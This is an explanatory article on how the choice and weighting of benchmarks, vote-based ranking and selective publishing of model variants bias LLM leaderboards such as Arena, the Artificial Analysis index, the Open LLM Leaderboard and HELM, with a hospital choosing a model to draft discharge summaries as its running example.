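# How the choice of benchmarks biases LLM leaderboards, and what domain experts can do about it

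## What is an LLM leaderboard, and what does selection bias mean here?

An LLM leaderboard is a published ranking of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers use leaderboards to follow progress, and buyers use them to decide which model to pay for. Most leaderboards rank models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, for instance a thousand multiple-choice questions and an answer key.

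Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft its discharge summaries, the letters in which hospital doctors tell a patient's family doctor what they found, what they did and which medicines the patient should now take. A staff member recommends the model at the top of a medical leaderboard. That leaderboard is based only on exam questions, so the staff member is assuming that the model that answers them best also writes the best summaries.

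### From a field to a ranking

The people who run a leaderboard pick a field, such as medicine or programming, and choose benchmarks for it. They score every model on each benchmark, combine each model's scores into one number and rank the models by it.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), a survey of medical rankings, describes the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, which the hospital might well have found. Its operators wanted a broad assessment of medical knowledge and reasoning. They chose MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, along with two other medical question sets and the medical and biological parts of a general knowledge test. The leaderboard measures accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly.

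A model that scores s₁, s₂, … on the benchmarks gets an aggregate score of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where the weights w add up to 1. Some operators make all the weights equal, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, does not. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and divides each quarter unevenly among two or three benchmarks. For this version the company added two benchmarks, upgraded three and dropped three. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The company describes the index as covering "tasks reflecting real-world usage today", but a hospital that needs a model to write letters and not software might not want coding to count for a quarter of the score.

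### Rankings by vote

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than an answer key. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from match results (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). Each model i gets a strength βᵢ, and the predicted chance that model i beats model j is exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)). The software picks the strengths that best fit the votes. This method accounts for the strength of each opponent and can compare two models that have never been paired.

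The two kinds of leaderboard can disagree. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models on the benchmark-based index, with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In Arena's overall ranking for 16 to 22 November, it ranked seventh with 1503 points, against 1527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The Arena figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese news site IT之家, which notes that the votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure absolute ability. The 24-point gap is also small, since on the conventional Elo scale it means the leader wins about 53% of its direct encounters with Claude Fable 5.2.

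Arena's visitors, not its staff, select the questions used to compare models. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the requests concerned programming and software development. Another 205 were versions of one trick question, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A hospital that consults Arena is therefore relying largely on the preferences of programmers and hobbyists. The ranking also changed with the topic. The ranking for data processing and analysis had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three of them were in the top five for data processing.

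### The wrong people in the survey

Suppose a town council wants to know whether residents would like later buses, and its interviewers question a thousand people in a car park. Even if they record and count every answer correctly, the result will mislead the council, because people who drive into town are not the ones who would take the last bus home. Interviewing ten thousand people in the same car park would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

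A leaderboard has the same fault, called benchmark selection bias, when its tasks differ systematically from the uses for which readers rely on its ranking. The tasks are the sample, and those uses are the population. In the hospital's case, the sample is exam questions and the population is discharge summaries.

Survey researchers guard against this by drawing people at random from a list of the population. Benchmark builders seldom do anything similar. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. It treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and examines how the builders chose them. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any part, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of the paper's examples shows how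 a convenient source can distort a test without anyone noticing. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows their questions doesn't test how well a model handles harder numbers.

Whether a leaderboard is biased depends on what its reader wants a model to do. A publisher that wants a model to explain exam questions to medical students could use the hospital's leaderboard without any trouble.

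A biased sample doesn't always put the models in the wrong order. Suppose model A gets 92% of the exam questions right and model B gets 88%, but the hospital's own doctors would accept 70% of A's letters without changes and 81% of B's. The leaderboard ranks A first, but the hospital should buy B. If the doctors would instead accept 85% of A's letters, A would be the better choice, and the leaderboard's ranking would be right even though it is based on exam questions rather than letters. The harm therefore depends on how closely models' skill at one task follows their skill at another, which can only be found by measuring it.

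### Other things that go wrong with a ranking

Several other faults can spoil a leaderboard, and their remedies do nothing for the hospital.

Random error comes from the limited number of questions or votes, and it shrinks as that number grows. It is often large. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a general ranking that averages six benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support. More exam questions would separate such models more reliably, but only by how well they answer exam questions.

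Contamination means that test items are in a model's training data, so the model can score by recall. Leaderboard operators respond by keeping test material private, and 60% of the Artificial Analysis index is now based on private test sets or held-out answers. This doesn't remove selection bias, because operators still choose which tasks to test.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index for this reason. Even a benchmark that is far from saturated can test the wrong thing.

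Poor weighting is a similar problem to selection bias, but the leaderboard includes the right benchmarks in the wrong proportions. The hospital's leaderboard, for example, would be poorly weighted if it included a letter-writing test but gave it 2% of the total score. A reader who can see the separate scores can easily reweight them, but reweighting can't add a task that the operators left out.

### Selecting models instead of tasks

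*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which made "selection bias" a familiar phrase in discussions of leaderboards, is about the selection of models rather than benchmarks. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the one with the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

This helps a company even if all its variants are equally good. Every Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some come out too high by luck, and the highest of 27 has probably benefited from more luck than a single estimate would. In symbols, the expected value of max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ) is greater than that of any single estimate β̂ₖ. To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other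 models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores means nothing. That is correct, but it hardly answers the complaint, because a company that publishes its highest score benefits from luck within the error margin. Arena's other objection is stronger. By its own analysis, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They acknowledge that eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

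Yang and Chen later worked out why no single correction fits every case. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and the more alike they are, the less a company gains from picking the best. In their calculations, 27 related variants need the same safety margin as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Outsiders cannot observe how alike a company's unpublished variants are. Arena's published rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several variants before release and receive the results privately. If the company then releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. A copy of the policy that Arena dates to 30 April 2026 has the same provisions.

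Arena could publish every variant that anyone ever tested, and the hospital would be no better off. Its trouble lies with the tasks.

### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have long asked whether a test does the job people use it for, and they have terms for discussing this. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies those terms to medical LLM benchmarks. The practical driving test is an easy way to learn them.

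Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent the whole field it is meant to cover. A driving test held only on dry suburban streets at noon has low content validity because it leaves out motorways, darkness and rain. One can check content validity by listing what belongs to the field and marking what the test includes. Alaa and colleagues cite such a check on a well-known depression questionnaire, which covered six of nine diagnostic criteria well and two partly, and missed agitation altogether.

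Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test. For the driving test, we could check whether people who pass with few faults have fewer accidents in the following years.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A learner may pass a driving test because she can drive, or because her instructor rehearsed the examiner's usual route with her. Many psychologists now treat construct validity as the overarching idea and the other two as kinds of evidence for it.

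A test with poor content validity can still have good criterion validity. The test on dry streets, for example, may predict accidents if people who drive well at noon also drive well at night. Benchmark selection bias is a lack of content validity in a leaderboard as a whole, and checking criterion validity shows how much harm it does. Alaa and colleagues propose comparing a model's MedQA score with its accuracy in diagnosing real patients from hospital records. The hospital could compare leaderboard scores with how many corrections its doctors have to make to each model's draft letters.

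Examiners have refined licensing exams over decades using the performance of human candidates, and for humans they are a useful proxy, much as the SAT is a proxy for success at college. Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for LLMs. A young doctor who passes has also had years of training in things the exam doesn't test, and a model's score doesn't guarantee that it has learned them. Benchmark builders often don't show that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence for their benchmark's construct validity.

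### The claim about experts

Sayed and Schuldt, computer scientists at the University of Basel, list benchmark selection bias among the general problems of leaderboards. They write that the choice of benchmarks can be subjective, so a leaderboard may misrepresent how useful its benchmarks are for practical work, especially in fields such as medicine. They conclude that continuous participation by experts in the field is "essential".

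They make the whole argument in two sentences, with one reference. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "task selection bias" for the way the choice of tasks favours some machine-learning methods over others. That supports the part of their argument about choice, but it does not show that doctors would choose better than computer scientists, or that they would have to stay involved after choosing once. A doctor from the hospital's wards would see within minutes that the leaderboard contains no discharge summaries, but it is much less obvious that she could write a fair test of them, or that her colleagues would agree with her marks.

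## How much does the choice of benchmarks change the ranking?

When a leaderboard replaces one benchmark with another, two models can swap places even though neither has changed. This happens mostly among models with similar scores. A weak model usually stays near the bottom whichever benchmarks the operators choose, but the choice often decides which strong model comes first.

### When does the leader change?

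If model A scores A₁, A₂, … on the benchmarks and model B scores B₁, B₂, …, with weights w₁, w₂, … as before, A ranks above B only if

w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … > 0.

Each term is A's lead on one benchmark multiplied by that benchmark's weight. Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero, so choosing benchmarks is an extreme way of choosing weights. If A scores higher on every benchmark, no choice can put B first. The choice matters when each model is ahead somewhere, as in this invented example:

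| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exam | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Second exam | 0.93 | 0.88 | +0.05 |
| Note writing | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Billing codes | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.12 |

A leaderboard that gives equal weight to the two exams and note writing puts A first, by 0.867 to 0.860. If the operators replace the second exam with billing codes, B leads by 0.773 to 0.723. A comes first in only one of the four possible sets of three benchmarks.

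A small change in weights would change which model leads that leaderboard. With only exams and note writing included, A leads as long as the exams carry more than 0.08/0.13, or about 62%, of the weight. Two exams out of three benchmarks carry 67%, so A leads. One exam alongside note writing would carry 50%, and B would lead. Operators can therefore decide which model leads, without meaning to, by including two benchmarks that test nearly the same thing. Dehghani and colleagues point to a real case in VTAB, a suite of 19 vision tasks, where two tasks use the same pictures and so give those pictures extra weight.

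A benchmark's influence also depends on how much the models' scores on it vary. Billing codes move the result more than either exam does, because the models are 12 points apart on them. A benchmark on which every model scored 97% would have no influence, whatever its weight. Researchers also test game-playing programs on a set of Atari video games, where a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the average because the programs score orders of magnitude higher than humans on them. Many researchers now report the median instead, and Dehghani and colleagues found that the median and the average rank the programs in different orders.

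### Win rates depend on who else is listed

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of uneven gaps by counting wins and ignoring their margins. One is HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University. With n benchmarks and m models, each model has n(m − 1) head-to-head comparisons, and its win rate is the share it wins.

Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three benchmarks and loses to it on the third. With no other models on the list, A's win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. The operators then add models C and D, which both lose to A and B on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third. A now beats all three rivals on each of the first two benchmarks and none on the third, for a win rate of 6/9. B beats C and D on each of the first two and all three rivals on the third, for a win rate of 7/9. B now leads, although A still beats it on the first two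 benchmarks.

This happens with real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 older models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as win rates. Claude 3 Opus came third. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. They could produce such a flip in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined. The paper combined several measures on one subject, but the arithmetic is the same for several benchmarks.

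No way of counting wins removes the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting system has to give up some reasonable requirement, and *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates his theorem with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. A method that uses only the order of the models on each task should meet three requirements: no single task dictates the whole ranking, model A ranks above model B if A wins on every task, and the order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each task, whichever other models are on the list. With at least three tasks and three models, no such method can meet all three for every possible set of results, and win rates fail the third.

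An operator could meet that demand by ranking A above B whenever A wins on more benchmarks. C and D could then no longer affect their order, but the results may form a cycle. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so none of the three could come first. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched sets of three measures. They also proved that cycles cannot occur if the results follow certain patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be lined up so that performance on every measure has a single peak and falls away on both sides. For 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, this pattern held in all 57 subjects. An operator can check for it before adopting the rule.

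Average scores don't have this weakness, since adding C and D doesn't change the averages of A and B. Operators therefore have to choose between averages, which are affected by uneven gaps, and win rates, where adding models can change the order of those ranked above them.

### The benchmark lottery

In the best-known measurement of this effect, from 2021, Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a suite that tests language understanding. They ranked the models by average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another on the top three or top five places.

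They called this a lottery because a method's success depends partly on whether it suits the tasks that researchers happen to favour. The number of winners may overstate the problem for someone choosing between today's commercial models. Most of the 55 were variants of one basic design, with changes to details such as the activation function, and similar models are likely to have similar scores. The count also includes every lead, even those small enough to be due to chance.

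One study compared 32 vision models on VTAB, which has three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, images from specialist equipment (including tissue samples and retinal scans), and mostly computer-generated scenes in which the model must, for instance, count objects or judge a distance. A different model won each group, and 12 different models won at least one of the 19 individual tasks. On some tasks, the order of the models tended to run opposite to the overall ranking. A hospital that wanted help with retinal scans would learn little from a model's success at judging distances in a simulated maze. Rankings also vary by type of task in MedHELM, a medical suite that clinicians helped to build.

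On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process very long inputs, a model called BigBird had the best overall score without coming first on any individual task. Someone who needed a model for only one of these tasks would have done better with a different one. Leaving out a path-tracing task put the standard Transformer first overall, and leaving out a task with nested lists of operations put the Sparse Transformer first.

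In a sample of different selections of SuperGLUE tasks, three of the model designs never reached the top five. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a suite can be quite good at filtering out designs that do poorly on most tasks, even when it's a poor guide to which of the others is best.

### Why the broad order survives

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that about 23% of model pairs switch order from one benchmark to the other.

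Statisticians look for the source of such correlations with factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in a table of scores could come from one hidden quantity that every model has to some degree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis data on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% in a different data set, with up to three factors larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large factor and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second factor are good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself, and weak at vision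 and mathematics.

The effect on rankings follows from the formula. Imagine that a model's score on any benchmark is its general strength g plus a quirk, a number that says how much better or worse it does on that particular benchmark. A's lead over B in the aggregate score is then

(gA − gB) + (the weighted average of the differences between their quirks).

The weights add up to 1, so they cannot affect the first part. They can only change the second. Suppose scores vary across the whole field with a standard deviation of 20 points, and general strength accounts for 75% of the variance. The quirks then have a standard deviation of 10 points. If two models differ by 20 points in general strength, an average over ten benchmarks will practically never put them in the wrong order. If they differ by 2 points, the weaker model will come out ahead in about a third of all selections of ten benchmarks.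 (The calculation treats quirks as independent and bell-shaped. Among strong models on easy benchmarks they are probably smaller than this.)

A factor that accounts for most of the variation among 156 models may account for little of it among the best five, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. Including a wide range of models also makes benchmarks seem to agree more than they do on those top models. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. One benchmark in its collection has results for models as far apart as GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

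It isn't clear what the common factor is. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed mainly to reflect model size. When the analysis accounted for size separately, this factor disappeared and the statistical fit improved. If the same is true of other data sets, the common factor is a poor guide to differences between models of similar size.

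The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from successive periods on four benchmarks. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. That would make the choice of benchmarks more important. But Krakauer had complete data for only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one, and calls the results provisional. The analysis of 156 models is much stronger evidence, and it suggests that one factor still dominates.

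Some organisations deliberately rely on the common factor. Epoch AI, for example, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. This is a sensible way to follow progress over several years, but it is less useful to the hospital, which wants to know each model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

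### What happens to near-ties

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether the ranking of nearly tied models depends on which questions count within five well-known benchmarks. Some questions favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over another family of the same general ability. Zheng and Yang kept only the half of the questions that showed little of this bias, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. To keep the test fair, they chose the questions using models from half of the developers and ranked models from the other half.

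The overall ranking barely changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families switched places. But among pairs whose scores had been within one percentage point, 31% to 47% switched on four of the five benchmarks. If the original leads had no predictive value, about 50% would have switched.

Any shorter test will reverse some close results by chance, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, a typical random half reversed 18.5% of the near-ties, compared with 47.1% for the chosen half. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the random and chosen halves both reversed about a third, so the choice of questions had no effect beyond chance. No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so a reader can't correct for the effect by, say, taking a point off every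 Llama model.

Changing the questions within a single benchmark, while keeping the same subjects, reversed the order of these nearly tied models. Replacing a whole exam with a letter-writing test is a larger change, and there is no reason to expect the order of closely ranked models to be any more stable under it.

### Diversity against stability

An operator who worries about the lottery might add more benchmarks and make them more varied. This covers more of the field, but it also makes the ranking depend more on how the benchmarks are weighted. The weights make no difference if a suite is one task copied a hundred times, because every copy ranks the models the same way, and they matter most when every task puts the models in a different order.

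Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and stability in seven existing suites that rank models by average score. Their measure of diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and 1 when the rankings are unrelated. To measure stability, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards the level of guessing and shrinks the gaps between models, but preserves their order on that task. In the average, it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

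More diverse suites were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of model pairs that the search could reverse. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the search reversed 12% of the pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54% of the pairs among the top 100 models, with one model moving about 85 places.

These are worst cases, in which the search could cut a task's influence to 1% or less of its original level, which few operators would do. In a milder and more informative version, no task could lose more than half its influence, yet the search still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model about 45 places. The researchers suggest this is partly because almost anyone could submit a model to that leaderboard.

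When models are ranked by win rate, adding weaker models can reorder the top fifth of the ranking. In more than half of the eleven suites examined, adding a well-chosen set of weaker models moved at least one model in the top fifth by half the length of that group or more.

Stability alone is not a good reason for operators to prefer a suite. A medical leaderboard of five similar exams would be very stable, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about letters. Instability in a diverse suite often means that the models have different strengths. Buyers need to know about those differences, and combining the scores into one number hides them.

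### Publishing a range of ranks

One remedy is to replace each model's single rank with a range. An operator can recompute the ranking for many selections of benchmarks, or many sets of weights, and report each model's best and worst rank. In the invented example with exams, notes and billing codes, both models would range from first to second. It would help to add that A came first in only one of four selections.

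Other ranges allow for luck in the questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates how likely each model is to hold each rank, and groups models with overlapping ranges into tiers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, the top tier has 13 models if each range covers the central 80% of a model's likely ranks, and 29 if it covers 99%. A software company could reasonably pick the cheapest model in the top tier if its own work resembles the test problems.

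Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, predict a model's rank on a task that isn't on the leaderboard. They first compare every pair of models on each existing task and identify the differences that are too large to be due to chance. If three out of 15 models are clearly better than a given model and seven are clearly worse, its true rank on that task is between 4th and 8th. They then collect the ranges from all the tasks, trim the extremes at both ends, and use the remaining range as the forecast for a new task.

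A trial of the method covered 15 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older general knowledge test. The data could not separate any of the models in abstract algebra, but the models fell into clear groups in high-school macroeconomics. Only Llama 3 70B Instruct had a stable rank across subjects. The forecasts were guaranteed only to be right at least 45% of the time, and a stricter guarantee would have required wider ranges.

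The guarantee also depends on the new task coming from the same source as the old ones. If it does, it is equally likely to fall anywhere among them, and the old tasks show how much variation to expect. Another MMLU subject would qualify, but writing a discharge summary wouldn't. The forecast for that task could be badly wrong, and the hospital couldn't tell from the calculation.

### Choosing a smaller set that keeps the ranking

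Running every model on every benchmark is expensive, so some researchers look for a small set of tasks that gives the same ranking as the full set. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compare several ways to find such a set. In the simplest, they describe each data set by features such as its size and start with the data set least like the average. They then keep adding whichever data set is least like those already chosen.

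The benefit of choosing data sets carefully varies by field. For programs that classify time series, such as heart traces or sensor readings, the best selection method needed only five of 112 data sets to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.95 with the full one. Careful selection also beat random selection on 57 language tasks, but it made little difference for recommender systems, which suggest films or products.

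This saves money and guards against an unlucky small selection. But Gusev and Zaytsev's method aims to match the full benchmark's ranking, so it reproduces any bias in the full benchmark. If 112 exams are the wrong test of letter writing, five exams chosen to match their ranking will be wrong in the same way.

### Letting readers set the weights

A leaderboard can also publish the separate scores and let readers choose the weights. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this with the Arena votes. It shows the topics of visitors' requests as a tree. Users pick the topics they care about, read sample requests to check what each topic covers, and decide how much each should count, and the ranking changes accordingly. A team that needs a mathematics tutor would find that the model minimax-m1, 19th overall, is first in mathematics.

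Ten people with experience building or testing AI models tried the tool in a qualitative study. The results suggest that it helped them understand what the ranking was based on, but the study couldn't establish that they ended up with better models.

Narrowing the topic also leaves fewer votes for ranking models. The finest division, into 400 topics, has about 340 votes per topic. Each vote involves two of the 53 models, so a typical model has about 13 comparisons in a topic, which is far too few to rank it. Users have to choose between a broad topic that is only partly relevant and a narrow one with very uncertain results.

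Changing the weights can't improve the underlying scores. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematics questions that only one of the two competing models had answered correctly, according to two other AI models that checked the answers. Visitors who picked a winner chose the correct answer only 74% of the time. Giving mathematics more weight would also give more weight to their mistaken votes.

When weights can be chosen freely, any model that leads on at least one benchmark will rank first if that benchmark is given enough weight. A salesperson can therefore nearly always find a "customised" ranking that favours their product. A hospital can protect itself by setting its weights before it looks at the scores, for instance by basing them on how many letters, notes and billing codes its staff write in a month.

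### Tasks that nobody has tested

Suppose the hospital does this count and finds that a share u of its work has no benchmark at all. On the tested work, A leads by d. On the untested work, A's lead is some unknown number x, which is negative if B is better. A's lead on all of the hospital's work is then

(1 − u)d + ux.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so x could be anything from −1 to 1. If A leads by 0.05 on the tested work, the hospital can be certain that A is better overall only if less than 4.8% of its work is untested. If the hospital makes the less cautious assumption that B is at most 0.10 better on the untested work, A would still be at least as good overall with up to a third of the work untested.

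The common factor partly supports an assumption like that, because a model that does well on the tested tasks will probably do fairly well on others. But researchers can find a common factor only among tasks that already have benchmarks, and those may be the tasks that were easiest to collect and mark. To learn x for discharge summaries, somebody has to gather real cases, have both models write the letters and decide which letters are good enough to send.

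## Who decides what a leaderboard includes, and on what grounds?

Gathering real cases is slow, so the people who run leaderboards usually start from existing tests. Company or university staff run the best-known general leaderboards. Three of these teams have published which tests they included, which they removed, and most of their reasons.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, started its leaderboard in 2023 because its researchers couldn't reproduce other developers' scores. Developers published scores without the code behind them, and often used prompts or settings that raised their model's scores. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a Hugging Face staff account from 2024, describes the solution, which was to ask every model the same questions in the same order. The first set of benchmarks included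 MMLU and tests of school science (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday common sense (HellaSwag) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA).

In June 2024 the staff replaced all the benchmarks. Models had reached human level on three of them, and some developers had trained on data that contained questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Researchers had also found mistakes in MMLU's answer key. On GSM8K, the software wrongly treated a colon as the end of an answer, which lowered the scores of wordy models, some of them to zero.

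The new set had six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA's science questions, competition mathematics, BBH's 23 hard tasks, long puzzles such as murder mysteries, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. The staff wanted good questions, fair scoring, no known contamination and skills that interested their users. They let users vote on which models to test first, but chose the benchmarks themselves.

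They also changed how the average is calculated. Suppose model A scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. With a plain average, A leads by 26 to 25. But guessing earns about 50 on the second test, so neither model has shown any knowledge there. The new rule rescales each test so that the guessing level becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 100. If scores below the guessing level count as 0, A's average falls to 2 and B's to 5.

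Hugging Face points out that rescaling scores so that random guessing earns zero changes the benchmarks' weights. A one-point lead on a two-option test then counts as two points, and a one-point lead on GPQA, which has four options, counts as 1.33. An operator who weights every benchmark equally still has to choose how to scale the scores.

Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after testing more than 11,000 models.

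### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis revises its index much more often. According to its version history, the company changed the list of benchmarks five times between January and October 2026, not counting upgrades to newer versions of the same test.

| Version in 2026 | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics) |
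| 4.1, June | IFBench (following instructions) | None |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AA-Briefcase (long business projects), GDP.pdf (long professional documents) |
| 4.3, September | τ³-Banking (customer service) | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across office software) |
| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) |

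The company usually justifies replacing a benchmark by saying that it no longer separates the best models, that developers could train for it, or that another benchmark is closer to real work. AI companies' marketing had long cited the three benchmarks removed in January, VentureBeat reported. To make it harder to train for the test, the company raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers from 20% in June to 60% in October.

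Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA to its index in January, and by June the benchmark had the largest weight in the index, 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September the company halved that weight, and in October it removed the benchmark without giving a reason in the announcement. Anyone who chose a model from the June ranking was relying most heavily on a test that the company dropped four months later. The company still runs GDPval-AA outside the index.

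The version history does not tie the weights to any count of what people use models for, and the weights don't follow the number of tasks either. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from only four business projects and carries 15% of the weight, while AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks and carries 5%. Vals AI, another company that tests models, weights three sectors by their contribution to US GDP, according to aidanvyas's personal benchmark page. Finance, at about $2 trillion, therefore counts more than five times as much as law, at about $360 billion. This explicit rule is easier to defend than round-number weights, but it isn't based on how much help each sector needs from a language model.

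People from industry built the AA-Briefcase projects, and scientists review the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, but staff at Artificial Analysis decide which benchmarks count toward the index and how much. They also run HealthBench, a test of replies in health conversations, but give it no weight. The company publishes separate indices for law, health and finance, and the health index would suit the hospital better than the headline ranking. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the main index as a metric "for developers".

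### HELM

The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University introduced HELM in 2022. Its researchers first listed what they thought a language model should be tested on, then looked for data. They made a table that crossed 16 core scenarios with seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and filled 98 of its 112 cells. Readers could see that the other 14 were empty, whereas gaps in a plain list of benchmarks are harder to notice.

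The researchers also chose the models. Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, HELM doesn't accept public submissions, which Sayed and Schuldt think may put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. HELM later expanded into several leaderboards for areas such as safety, medicine and Arabic. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists benchmarks including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, all of which Hugging Face had also picked.

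HELM stopped adding new evaluations on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software and the leaderboards available. Of these three general leaderboards, only the company's leaderboard is still changing its tests.

### What the usual grounds leave out

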